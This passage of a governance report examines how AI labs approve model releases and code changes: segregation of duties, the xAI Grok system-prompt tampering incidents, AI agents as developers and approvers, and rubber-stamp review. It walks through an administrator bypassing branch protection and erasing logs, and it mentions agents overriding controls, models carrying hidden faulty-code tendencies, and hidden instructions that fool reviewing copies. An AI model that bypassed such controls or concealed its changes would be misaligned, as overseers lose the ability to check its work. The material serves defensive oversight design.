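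DORA's later work examines the effects of AI tools. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. RedMonk (2025), a firm of industry analysts, noted that greater use of AI was now associated with faster delivery, whereas a year earlier it had been associated with slower delivery. It was still associated with less stable software. Google Cloud (2025) attributed the instability to a growing volume of changes at organisations without strong automated tests, version control and quick feedback. These findings are also correlations, and they aren't direct evidence about boards. But they suggest that a lab whose engineers write most of their code with AI will have far more changes than any committee could read, and will need automated checks whether or not it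 has a board.

### When nobody can roll the change back

Defenders of boards at AI labs can reasonably reply that the surveys measure ordinary software, where a failed change usually means that a service slows down or stops and engineers restore the old version. The best teams in the 2019 survey did so in under an hour, so it makes sense for them to release quickly, watch closely and repair what breaks. But a lab cannot reverse some of its decisions, such as publishing a model's weights.

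Failure rates also count all failures equally, regardless of severity. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year and 1,000 of them fail, one catastrophically. If a board prevented only the catastrophe, the failure rate would fall from 10% to 9.99%. That would justify having the board, but the drop would be too small for a survey to detect. For a lab that fears rare, severe harm, the missing correlation is therefore very weak evidence about whether a board is worthwhile.

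The surveys don't cover irreversible changes, but that doesn't show that boards handle them well. A board that reads a summary for two minutes will miss a dangerous model as easily as a faulty program. Large batches could also be a problem at AI labs. If every submission takes a month, a product team has an incentive to put a new model, three new tools and a looser filter into one request, which makes it harder for reviewers to tell which part creates the risk. And much of what a lab changes is ordinary software, to which DORA's findings apply directly.

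DORA's own advice is partly compatible with the case for approval boards. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends peer review and automated tests for individual changes, but it also recommends flagging high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny. It keeps a role for the board in coordinating teams, improving the process and weighing in on business decisions that need higher-level sign-off, such as the choice between time to market and business risk. Deciding whether to release a frontier model involves much the same choice.

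### Who approves models at three labs

The labs' published rules differ most in who advises and who decides. The rules change often, so the table gives the version each entry applies to.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and governance framework (May 2026) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025 to February 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) |
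| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards, with advice from inside and outside the company | Staff who prepare the response plan or safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more of the company's councils |
| Who can veto | The board of directors can reverse a decision; the advisory group cannot | In effect the officer, whose approval the policy requires | A council can withhold its approval |
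| What the lab publishes | Test results and safeguards, but not the group's full advice | Summaries of the assessments when it deploys a model | Test results, but not the councils' deliberations |

OpenAI's arrangement is the closest to a textbook change advisory board. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Management appoints the group's members. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can ask for reports. When OpenAI published its newer governance framework, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment decisions.

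In its governance framework, OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, informed by the group's recommendations, and includes foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. This is useful because later reviewers can check those conditions, for instance whether the model has since gained access to a tool that the justification ruled out. The framework is weaker on changes to the rules themselves, because the company presents material updates to the board committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is different from needing their consent. It publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

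Anthropic gave more authority to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved relevant training and deployment decisions under version 2.2 of its policy. The officer and the chief executive together judged whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether the existing ones were adequate. Before deployment, they had to share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. This gave the directors a chance to object, but the policy did not require their agreement before release.

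The officer had authority over training as well as release, which was a strength. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. This choice was a weakness because he shares responsibility for the research he may have to stop, although he also understands the models better than almost any outsider could and has the standing to disagree with the chief executive.

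On paper, committees at Google DeepMind have the authority to approve, which is stronger than an advisory role. When a model reaches an alert threshold (a test result suggesting that it may be close to a dangerous capability), the company draws up a response plan for approval by bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model has reached a critical capability level, the same kind of body must find its safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable) adequate before general release. But the framework does not specify which council has the final word, how its members vote, or what happens if two councils disagree, so an outsider could not tell whether a particular approval had followed the rules.

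None of the three documents gives a veto to anyone outside the company and its board, although a regulator could be a change authority under ITIL. None of them commits the lab to publishing dissents either. Readers of a model's safety documentation can learn what the tests found and what the lab decided, but usually not whether an adviser wanted to wait.

### A few large decisions and hundreds of small ones

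A lab may face about ten decisions a year as serious as starting a frontier training run or making a major release. A board is well suited to these decisions if it has time. With ten a year, members can spend two or three weeks reading for each, which no IT board has time for. They can question the people who ran the tests, ask for another test and meet again to consider the result. The board should include specialists in the relevant dangers, someone who knows the lab's security, and someone who would have to deal with the consequences of a failure.

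Advice alone is not enough for decisions of this kind. The chief executive answers to investors for delays, and advisers the chief executive appoints can do little if their warning is inconvenient. At least one person with no stake in the launch date should be able to refuse approval, so the highest tier of the scheme set out earlier requires consent from both the chief executive and a safety committee of the board. A named individual should still sign, and give written reasons for departing from any advice, so that someone is personally responsible for the decision.

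Giving more approvers a veto stops more dangerous proposals but also more safe ones. Suppose each approver would refuse 60% of dangerous proposals and 10% of safe ones. If two approvers judge independently and either can refuse, they stop 84% of the dangerous proposals and 19% of the safe ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile when the harm would be irreversible. But these figures hold only if the approvers judge independently, and two approvers who rely on the same summary from the same team will tend to make the same mistakes. A second veto helps most when its holder has separate expertise or evidence.

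Small changes need nearly the opposite treatment. If a lab made 300 of them a year and sent each to a weekly meeting, each would wait three and a half days on average, or more than 1,000 days in total, and the members would spend only a few minutes on it. A colleague who knows the code can review the change the same day and is more likely to find a fault. Software can enforce the limits. DORA gives the example of an automatic check that blocks any change that would raise computing costs above a set threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

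Staff also need to know which route a change will take. In the 2019 survey, respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers, whatever the process was. This is another self-reported correlation, but clear instructions take little effort to write, and a team that has them has less excuse for choosing the wrong route.

The board then handles small changes by setting limits and revising them. It can decide which kinds of job qualify for automatic approval, study failures and near misses, and check whether teams are splitting large requests into small ones. This takes a few hours a month and leaves members the rest of their time for the ten decisions that need it.

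## Separating who builds, who approves and who releases

A board's review of a model is wasted if an engineer can release the model without the board's approval. Segregation of duties is meant to prevent this. Companies decide which duties one person must not combine, then set up their systems to enforce the separation.

### Which duties conflict

GAO's audit manual lists 19 IT functions that may conflict, including programming, testing, authorising changes, moving code into use and monitoring logs. Nineteen functions make 171 pairs, far more than most companies could staff separately, so under the manual organisations choose which pairs to separate according to risk. The table reduces the functions to seven duties, using the billing program and its 2% discount as the example.

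| Duties to keep apart | What one person could do with both |
|---|---|
| Requesting and approving | A sales manager whose bonus depends on revenue asks for a version without the discount, and approves the request |
| Developing and testing | A programmer who misread the contract tests the program against the same misreading, and it passes |
| Developing and approving | A programmer hides an extra change inside a routine one and signs it off |
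| Developing and releasing | A programmer obtains approval for one version and puts another into use |
| Approving and releasing | An approver releases a version that nobody has examined and fills in the approval afterwards |
| Administering access and any other duty | An administrator grants herself whatever permission she lacks |
| Reviewing logs and any duty that the logs record | The person who broke a rule decides whether to report it |

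Separating development from testing mainly catches honest mistakes, while the other separations also make fraud harder. Auditors pay particular attention to the separation between developing and releasing. GAO's manual says programmers should not be able to move code into production (the live system) or have access to production software and data. *IT controls and ICFR* (2024), a paper by the audit firm KPMG, reports that material weaknesses caused by poor change management often arise because the same people have access to both development and production.

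Approval and release are the least dangerous duties to combine, provided that someone else wrote the code. Under GAO's manual, only the people who use the system should start transactions or authorise changes to transaction data, and they should not be able to alter the program. A billing clerk can therefore issue a refund but cannot change how the program calculates prices, and a programmer can do neither alone.

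### How systems enforce the separation

A policy can assign duties to different people, but permissions determine what each person can do. Programmers keep their code in a repository, which stores every version and records who changed it. They work on separate copies called branches, and the company builds the live program from the main branch. An administrator can set the repository to reject any change to that branch unless a second person has approved it and the automated tests have passed. The repository should also cancel an approval if the author edits the code afterwards. Otherwise a programmer could get approval for a harmless version, then add another line before merging it into the main branch.

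A release pipeline then builds the program from the main branch and installs it in production, the live system. Developers cannot write to production but the pipeline's own account can, so anyone who can edit the pipeline's instructions controls the release. For this reason GAO's manual covers access to the tools that manage changes as well as to the code, and calls for organisations to keep development, testing and production separate.

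Permissions also go out of date. Suppose a developer joins the release team and keeps her old access. She can now both write and release code, although nobody decided that she should. Companies look for such cases in access reviews, often every quarter, in which each system's owner checks the accounts and removes permissions that people no longer need. GAO's manual has auditors inspect lists generated by the system, because a manager's list could omit a forgotten account. If the developer moved the day after a quarterly review, she would hold both permissions for about three months before the next one, so the reviewer should also check whether she used them.

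Repositories and pipelines can also remove the separation if a company sets them up loosely. KPMG's 2024 paper attributes a rise in change management deficiencies to DevOps tools and developers' greater autonomy over releases, but gives no figures for the rise.

### Administrators who can change the rules

Each of these barriers is a setting that somebody can change. Suppose an administrator has full control of both the repository and its log. At 2:00 a.m. she switches off the protection on the main branch. At 2:02 she merges a change that disables the discount, and at 2:05 she switches the protection back on. She then deletes the log entries for those five minutes and adds an approval in a colleague's name. An auditor who inspects the settings and records the next day will find a protected branch and an approved change.

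KPMG's 2024 paper warns that this "super-user" access can bypass other controls, so failing to restrict it can undermine all of them. GAO's manual says system administrators should not maintain the logging tools or review their reports. Commonly, the repository immediately sends each log entry to a second system, which a different team runs and which accepts new entries but no edits. The administrator can still switch off the protection, but she can't erase the evidence. If she stops the repository from sending entries, the gap will look suspicious. The logging team may be able to tamper with the log but cannot change the billing program, so a concealed change would take two people.

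Organisations should also keep a complete list of everyone with a privileged account, specify which tasks they may use it for, and monitor its use. Many grant administrator rights only for a stated job and for a few hours at a time. Organisations can also check for changes without relying on the log, by comparing a hash of the approved program with a hash of the live one. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in a file changes, so if the two differ, someone has altered the program since its approval. The administrator must not be able to edit the stored hash, or she could defeat this check too.

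### Teams too small to separate the duties

The PCAOB accepts in AS 2201 that a smaller, less complex company may have too few accounting staff to segregate duties and may use alternative controls. These compensating controls cover the risk left by a missing or weak control, and the auditor must evaluate whether they are effective. GAO's manual gives two examples, a supervisor's review of the work and later monitoring of the logs. Under the manual, auditors also check that someone properly approved each exception and that management knowingly accepted the remaining risk.

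Suppose a company's only programmer both writes and releases the billing program. Each month the finance manager could recalculate 25 randomly chosen invoices from the contracts. The manager would notice on the first invoice if the programmer had disabled a discount for everyone, but if he had disabled it for one invoice in a hundred, the sample would have only about a 22% chance of including an affected invoice. It would be better for the pipeline to notify the manager of every release, so that someone can compare the new code with the old. That person has to understand the code, because under AS 2201 a control is effective only if the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence.

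These controls usually detect a problem after it has happened. That is acceptable for billing errors, because the company can refund its customers, but if a log review reveals that an engineer published a model's weights, it is too late to undo the release. A small team at a lab can therefore rely on later review for changes it can roll back, but it needs a second person to approve irreversible changes in advance. A large lab also has less excuse than a small company for lacking a separate approver, since it can borrow one from another team.

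### The same separation at an AI lab

The table adapts the duties to training and deploying a model. Approval stays with the people named in the four-tier scheme, and separate staff still administer access and review logs. Labs disclose little about their internal permissions, so the last column describes common research habits rather than any lab's documented practice.

| Role | Duty | Should not also | Where research practice merges the roles |
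|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Proposes the run and chooses its data, aims and size | Approve the run or judge the results that decide whether it continues | The lead often operates the run |
| Run operator | Starts, restarts and stops the job | Change the approved data, tools or size | The operator often wrote the training code |
| Evaluator | Tests the model for dangerous capabilities | Train the model or report to the research lead | Researchers test their own models as they train them |
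| Holder of weights access | Copies or moves the model's weights | Approve a transfer or maintain the log of transfers | Many researchers can copy the weights, for convenience |
| Deployment engineer | Puts the model, its system prompt and its filters into use | Write or approve the change | One engineer writes a prompt and makes it live |

Researchers have good reasons to merge the first two roles. When a run becomes unstable at three in the morning, its designer is often the best person to fix it. If the run uses 50,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, each hour of waiting for a colleague costs $100,000. The lab can avoid most of this cost by approving limits in advance instead of every action. The software that allocates chips would store the approved data sources, tools, network access and total compute. The research lead could restart the job or adjust its learning rate (how strongly each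 batch of data changes the model), but the software would block connecting the model to the internet without a new approval. One person could then hold both roles safely, as long as that person could not edit the limits.

The evaluator's role is harder to combine with the others. Researchers need to test their own models to find faults, but they also want the run to continue, so someone else should produce the results that an approval depends on.

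Access to model weights is the lab's closest equivalent to administrator privileges. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere without the lab's filters, monitoring or any other deployment control. Most researchers only need to use a model, which they can do through an internal service that never gives them the weights. For the few who have to move the files, the storage system could require a second person to confirm each transfer.

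Separating all five roles for every experiment would slow research for little benefit. One researcher can fill every role in a Tier 1 job, because the allocation software already restricts the job to a pre-approved template. At Tiers 3 and 4, a different person should fill each role, except where software enforces the limits.

### Two unauthorised changes at xAI

In 2025 xAI twice blamed a single unauthorised change for its chatbot Grok's behaviour. Both were changes to Grok's system prompt.

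In February, users of the social network X noticed a new line in Grok's prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it because they thought it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed" xAI's culture, and that Musk had not been involved. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should, because the prompt was open to the public.

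Openness helped people find the change but did not prevent it. By Babuschkin's own account, one employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's agreement. He blamed the employee's unfamiliarity with the company's culture, but better permissions would have blocked the change however well the employee knew that culture.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) described it doing so when one user asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might have been a side effect of the same change, because the altered prompt reportedly told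 Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts, but xAI did not confirm a connection.

xAI had reversed the change by the time it published its explanation on 15 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company said that someone had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of its policies, and had circumvented its existing code review process for prompts. The news site VentureBeat published the statement, which contained three promises. xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public code repository, where anyone could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch for problems with Grok's answers around the clock.

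VentureBeat noted that xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got past review. Staff may have been able to edit the live prompt directly, with only a rule requiring review. Or there may have been a technical barrier that someone with privileged access bypassed. Either way, at least one person could change the prompt alone. A review rule without a technical barrier works only on people who choose to comply.

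Only the second of xAI's three promises would prevent another such change, and the company's statement did not describe the checks. The other two would help people notice one sooner. Publishing the prompt helps only if the public copy matches the live one, which outsiders cannot easily verify. A stronger design would send every prompt to the live service through a pipeline that accepts only approved versions from a protected branch, and would have a separate team investigate any mismatch between the live prompt and the branch.

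Even that would leave other ways to alter a chatbot. In April 2025, tests showed that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder inferred that the company might also be using further training or adjustments to the model's outputs. When someone called for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point". COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to put models and the products of fine-tuning, as well as system prompts, under access control and change management, with documented approvals.

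### AI agents as developers and approvers

Software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, now perform some of these duties too. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This self-reported figure covers who wrote the code, not who requested or approved it. The duty matrix, however, assumes that a developer is a person with a login and a job they could lose.

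Guidance on agents is recent and has little legal force. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes COSO's new publication as an aid to applying its framework, separate from the framework itself. COSO and KPMG write mainly for companies that use AI in their accounts and operations, not for those that build it, but both kinds of company face much the same problem in assigning responsibility for an agent's work.

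Suppose an engineer tells an agent to change the billing program. If the agent works under her account, the record will name her as the author, and the agent can do anything she can. If the agent has its own account, the record is more accurate, but she can now approve the code she told the agent to write. The protected branch requires an approver other than the author, and the agent is listed as the author, so the repository will accept her approval even though only one person has been involved.

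KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that running agents under a shared service account, rather than their own user IDs, weakens the audit trail. It recommends keeping an inventory that identifies who owns each agent, and treating agents as privileged actors, with only the access their task needs, traceable actions and a way for people to shut them down. A lab could build on this by recording, for each change an agent writes, both the agent and the person who instructed it. Both would count as the developer, and the repository would require approval from a different person.

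Whether one agent may approve another's work depends on what the approval is for. COSO says that release pipelines should include independent validation, human or automated, of AI-related changes. An agent can therefore test a change and block it. But for decisions with significant legal or business effects, COSO suggests keeping AI assistance separate from the authoritative decision. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* similarly recommends matching the amount of human review, approval and segregation to the risk of each use.

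A human approver who reads only a reviewing agent's summary or verdict does not provide an independent check. For financial controls, COSO similarly considers managers to be relying on AI if they approve a posting using only its output, but not if someone repeats the work on all or a sample of the items. When they rely on the AI, the company needs evidence such as the prompt, the settings and the model version.

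Two instances of the same model should not count as two people. KPMG warns that agents can collapse separate roles into a single process, and that a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent using it at once. Segregation of duties works partly because a dishonest employee has to persuade a colleague to take part, and the colleague may refuse or report it. Two copies of a model can fail together without one persuading the other. If training has given the model a hidden tendency to insert faulty code, the copy reviewing that code will probably tend to accept it, and a malicious instruction hidden in a file may work on both.

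A second copy is still a useful test because it may catch errors that vary from one attempt to the next. COSO lists comparing independent models as one way to validate outputs, and a model from another developer would share fewer faults. But a lab may not want to send its code to a competitor, and the lab's own older models may share training data and methods with the new one. Even two unrelated models provide little separation if one engineer writes the instructions for both.

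Checking each account separately can miss one person controlling several steps of a change through AI agents. Suppose one agent files a request, a second writes the code, a third tests it and a fourth releases it. Each has a single permission, so an access review finds no conflict, yet one engineer may direct all four. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* raises this problem for business software and asks whether companies check for conflicts along a whole chain of transactions or only for each identity within each system. A lab should trace every agent in the chain to the person who controls it, and treat all that person's agents as one actor.

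The table applies these principles to the seven duties. It is a proposal for labs and goes further than the published guidance.

| Duty | What an agent may do |
|---|---|
| Request | File a request if a named person answers for it |
| Develop | Write code under its own account, with its instructor on record |
| Test | Run tests, including some that the agent that wrote the code cannot see or edit |
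| Approve | Refuse any change, but approve none that needs individual approval |
| Release | Start a pipeline that it cannot edit, for an approved version only |
| Administer access | Nothing |
| Review logs | Flag suspicious entries for a person, but not dismiss them |

Under these rules, an engineer with ten agents still needs a colleague to approve every change above Tier 1, and the colleague's time may become the bottleneck. A lab could reduce that workload by moving more low-risk work into pre-approved classes, but it should not let agents manage permissions. KPMG warns that agents may exploit loopholes or override controls to complete a task. An agent that could edit both the branch protection and the log could bypass approval and remove the evidence.

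## The approval record and approvals that check nothing

An auditor usually arrives months after a change went live, when the people involved have forgotten the details or left, so the auditor depends on the change record. A good record lets someone who wasn't involved establish what changed, who agreed to it and on what evidence. But staff can fill in every field correctly even if the approver never looked at the change.

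### What the record has to hold

The IT Governance Institute gave auditors a short procedure for this in 2004. They pick some changes, check that staff adequately tested and approved each one before it went into production, and trace it back to the log of change requests and the supporting documents. GAO also expects an organisation to analyse a change before release, to keep the records for later review, and to update the baseline, which is the agreed description of how the system is set up. To pass these checks, a record needs at least the following:

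- the request, with its number in the log, its author and the reason
- the exact items that change, with their old and new versions
- the risk class and the person who set it
- the tests, their results, who ran them and on which version
- the decision, with the approver's name, the time and any conditions
- the release, with the time and the person or pipeline that carried it out
- the way back to the old version, and the result of the check after release

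Approval has to come before release, while the approver can still prevent harm. After release, refusing means withdrawing something customers already use, and few approvers will do that over a doubt. Emergency changes sometimes reverse the order, under their own rules. The approval and release times should come from the ticketing system and the release pipeline, because if staff type the dates themselves, a late signature looks the same as a timely one.

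The approval also has to name the exact version. If an approver examines build 212 of the billing program, and a programmer then changes the program and releases it as build 213, the record will still contain a request, passed tests and an approval dated before the release, but all of that evidence will concern build 212.

An AI model's name identifies its version even less reliably. Customers use a combination of weights, a system prompt, safety filters and tools, and a lab can change any of these without changing the name on its website. GAO's manual lists both the running version of a program and its test fixtures, the set-ups that testers use, among the items that an organisation controls. A lab should likewise control its test suite, because a team that drops 20 hard questions from the suite raises the model's score without making the model safer.

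A lab can use hashes to tie the approval to the whole combination. The pipeline hashes each component, writes the hashes and settings into one file, called a manifest, and hashes that file too. The evaluators put the manifest's hash on their results, and the approver signs for the same hash. At release, the pipeline recomputes everything and stops if anything differs. Even a new comma in the system prompt changes the hash, just as new weights do, so the lab needs a quick route for trivial edits, or staff will look for a way around the check.

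### An example record

The table shows an invented record for a Tier 3 change in the scheme set out earlier. A lab has fine-tuned a coding model it already sells and wants to let the model use the open internet for some business customers. The safety classifier is a separate model that scores requests and answers for danger and blocks those above a set threshold.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
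| Request | No. 417, 3 March, from the head of the coding product: web access for 400 business customers |
| Risk class | Compute 2, gain 2, access 3, reversibility 3, so Tier 3; independent reviewer agreed on 4 March |
| Weights | Hash 9f3c…e1, replacing 27ab…04 |
| System prompt | Version 41, hash 5d80…b7 |
| Safety classifier | Version 7, unchanged; blocks at 0.80 for cyberattacks and 0.65 for biological weapons |
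| Tools | Web browser without stored passwords; code runner without network access |
| Manifest | Hash c412…9a, covering the four entries above |
| Tests | Suite 12, run by the evaluation team on manifest c412…9a, 11 to 13 March. Harmful answers to 6 of 1,000 dangerous requests (limit 10). Obeyed hidden instructions on web pages in 3 of 200 trials (limit 4) |
| Earlier decision | Refused on 10 March: with prompt version 40, the model obeyed hidden instructions in 9 of 200 trials |
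| Approval | Head of safety, 16 March, 14:10, for manifest c412…9a, after technical review, reading 40 transcripts and having 50 tests rerun |
| Conditions | At most 400 customers; browser off within an hour of any confirmed attack through a web page |
| Expiry | 14 June, or any change to the manifest |
| Way back | Manifest 81fe…30; staff rehearsed the switch in 22 minutes |
| Release | Pipeline, 17 March, 09:02; live hash matched |
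| Later review | Due 31 March |

The record should include the earlier refusal so that a later reader knows the team passed on its second attempt, after rewriting the prompt, and can ask whether the new wording works against real attackers or only in the 200 trials. The approval needs an expiry date because the manifest covers only what the lab controls. Attackers learn new methods and websites change, so results from March are weaker evidence of the risk in June. The conditions also need enforcement. A limit of 400 customers should be a setting in the software, because otherwise the sales team may exceed it without noticing.

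Software can fill in most of these fields, but not the one that records the approver's judgement, which is also the easiest to fake.

### Why approvers stop looking

A rubber-stamp approval is a recorded approval by someone who did not examine the change closely enough to know whether to refuse it. Approvers rarely have to be lazy or dishonest to give one. Suppose an approver receives 500 requests a year, and five of them contain a serious fault. If reading a request properly takes two hours, reading them all takes 1,000 hours, more than half a working year. Signing each one after a minute's glance takes about eight hours. The approver who glances will still be right 495 times out of 500, and will be known as quick and helpful.

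Wrongly approving a change and wrongly refusing one also have very different consequences for the approver. A fault that gets through may not surface for months, and by then the approver shares the blame with the programmer, the testers and the managers. A refusal causes a delay that starts the same day and is blamed on the approver alone. If the refusal was right, the harm never happens and nobody can prove that it would have. At a lab whose chips sit idle until the approval arrives, everyone would know who was holding up the run.

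Deference makes it even harder for approvers to refuse a change. The requester nearly always understands the change better than the approver does, and at a lab may be a famous scientist or a vice-president with a launch date to meet. Approvers also defer to each other, since the third person to sign tends to assume that the first two have read the document.

Some approvers lack the expertise to judge a request, however much time they have. When auditors want to rely on control tests done by a company's own staff, the PCAOB requires them to assess the staff's competence and objectivity, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. A lab can hold its approvers to the same standard. A researcher on the model's team can understand the test results but is not objective, because they want the launch to go ahead. A company lawyer may have no stake in the launch but cannot judge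 the quality of the tests.

### What audit inspectors found

The best official evidence concerns management review controls, in which a manager compares recorded figures with expected ones and investigates large differences. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (Staff Audit Practice Alert 11, 2013) says that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that such a review works.

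The warning followed inspections of 309 audits at eight accounting firms. In 46 of them, or 15%, inspectors found that the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. In 39 of those 46, the firm also lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the financial statements. Inspectors found less serious faults in the work on controls in another 16% of the audits. The PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) listed among the failings insufficient testing of review controls, such as monthly comparisons of budgets with actual results.

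The 15% covers every kind of failing in the work on controls, and weak testing of reviews was only one of the frequent kinds. The inspectors were also judging auditors. They found that auditors had accepted reviews without enough proof, so the findings don't show how many of the managers had reviewed anything. But the PCAOB's staff reported similarly high levels of deficiencies in the inspections that followed. According to Compliance Week's *All Management Review Controls articles*, the board saw some improvement in its 2018 inspections but kept the subject as a focus for 2019.

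Alert 11 is more useful to a lab for its account of how to test a review. In its worked example, the financial controller of each of a company's four branches compares expenses each month with the forecast and the previous year. The controller investigates any difference above a threshold and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. The auditor first considers whether the threshold is low enough to catch errors that matter. Then, for selected months, the auditor repeats the analysis on the same data and compares the findings with the controller's. The auditor also observes some of the meetings or reads summaries of them, to see what the controller and the chief financial officer discussed and whether they corrected anything.

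The PCAOB's staff also explained that a review is generally more precise, and so more useful, when it covers detailed figures rather than totals and when it has a low threshold for investigation. The same applies to model tests. Suppose a lab sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests, 50 in each of 20 categories, and the model responds safely to all but ten requests about one kind of weapon. An approver who sees only the overall score of 99% would have no reason to object, even though the model responded unsafely to one in five requests in that category.

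A reviewer's data can also be wrong. Inspectors found that some auditors had tested a review but not the computer-generated report it relied on. Similarly, an approver at a lab might study a dashboard carefully without knowing that the product team chose which tests appear on it.

### Review when AI writes the code

Auditors were complaining about signatures before AI coding tools arrived and greatly increased the number of changes that need review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main branch. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It uses the company's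 own logs, which are stronger evidence of what reviewers do than the self-reported DORA surveys.

The company came close to its target in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests had a label attributing them to AI. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | By the end |
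|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume had tripled, the shares understate the shift. If they start from the same months as the volume figure, then for every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 of which had no human review, there were 310 at the end, about 99 of which had none. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers at this company seem to have had a nearly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and nearly all of their additional reviews were approvals without comment.

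AI-labelled pull requests also added to the load because they were larger, changing about 56% more lines than others after adjusting for author and month. Reviewers still checked the AI code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those with the AI label attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Review became thinner across the company because there was much more to review, which suggests that telling people to be stricter with AI code would not solve the problem.

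An approval without comment can still follow a close review, because a sound change may leave the reviewer with nothing to say. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-labelled work. He et al. took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures don't cover security holes, service failures or code that becomes hard to maintain. The measured outcomes may not have worsened because AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or because human reviews had never caught much.

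Under the PCAOB's standards, auditors must test a control directly and cannot infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts. That caution matters more at a lab, where the faults that approvals should stop are rare, so several years without one would be likely whether or not the review worked.

The company was also unusual in that it didn't limit spending on AI tools, had many new code repositories and measured success by merged pull requests, so reviewers elsewhere may face a slower rise. Late in the period, it began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review, which at least makes the absence of a human reviewer an open decision.

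### What a second approver adds

A common response to weak approval is to require another signature. How much this helps depends on whether the two approvers miss the same faults. Let each of them miss a given fault with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The probability that both miss is then the average of the product of the two numbers, which equals the product of their averages, *p*², plus their covariance, *r* × *p*(1 − *p*):

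P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If each approver misses 40% of faults, the formula gives 0.16 + 0.24 × *r*.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Extra faults the second approver catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12 |
| 0.75 | 34% | 6 |
| 1 | 40% | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second approver is half as useful as they would be if the two approvers' misses were independent. When the first misses a fault, the second also misses it 70% of the time. A single approver with enough time to cut the miss rate from 40% to 20% would do better than this pair.

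A second signature can make things worse, because each approver may take less care if they expect the other to read the request properly. Suppose a careful approver working alone has a miss rate of 40%, and two approvers' misses have a correlation of 0.5. If sharing the job raises each person's miss rate above about 52%, the two together miss more than the one careful approver would have missed alone.

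A lab can reduce the correlation by giving the approvers different evidence, such as the raw transcripts for one and the security logs for the other, and by hiding the first approver's decision until the second has recorded theirs.

There is some evidence on AI as the second reader, but it comes from reviews of scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. The overlap percentages measure shared criticisms, not shared misses, so they do not give a value for *r*, but they suggest that an AI reader adds more when paired with a person than with another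 AI.

### Remedies

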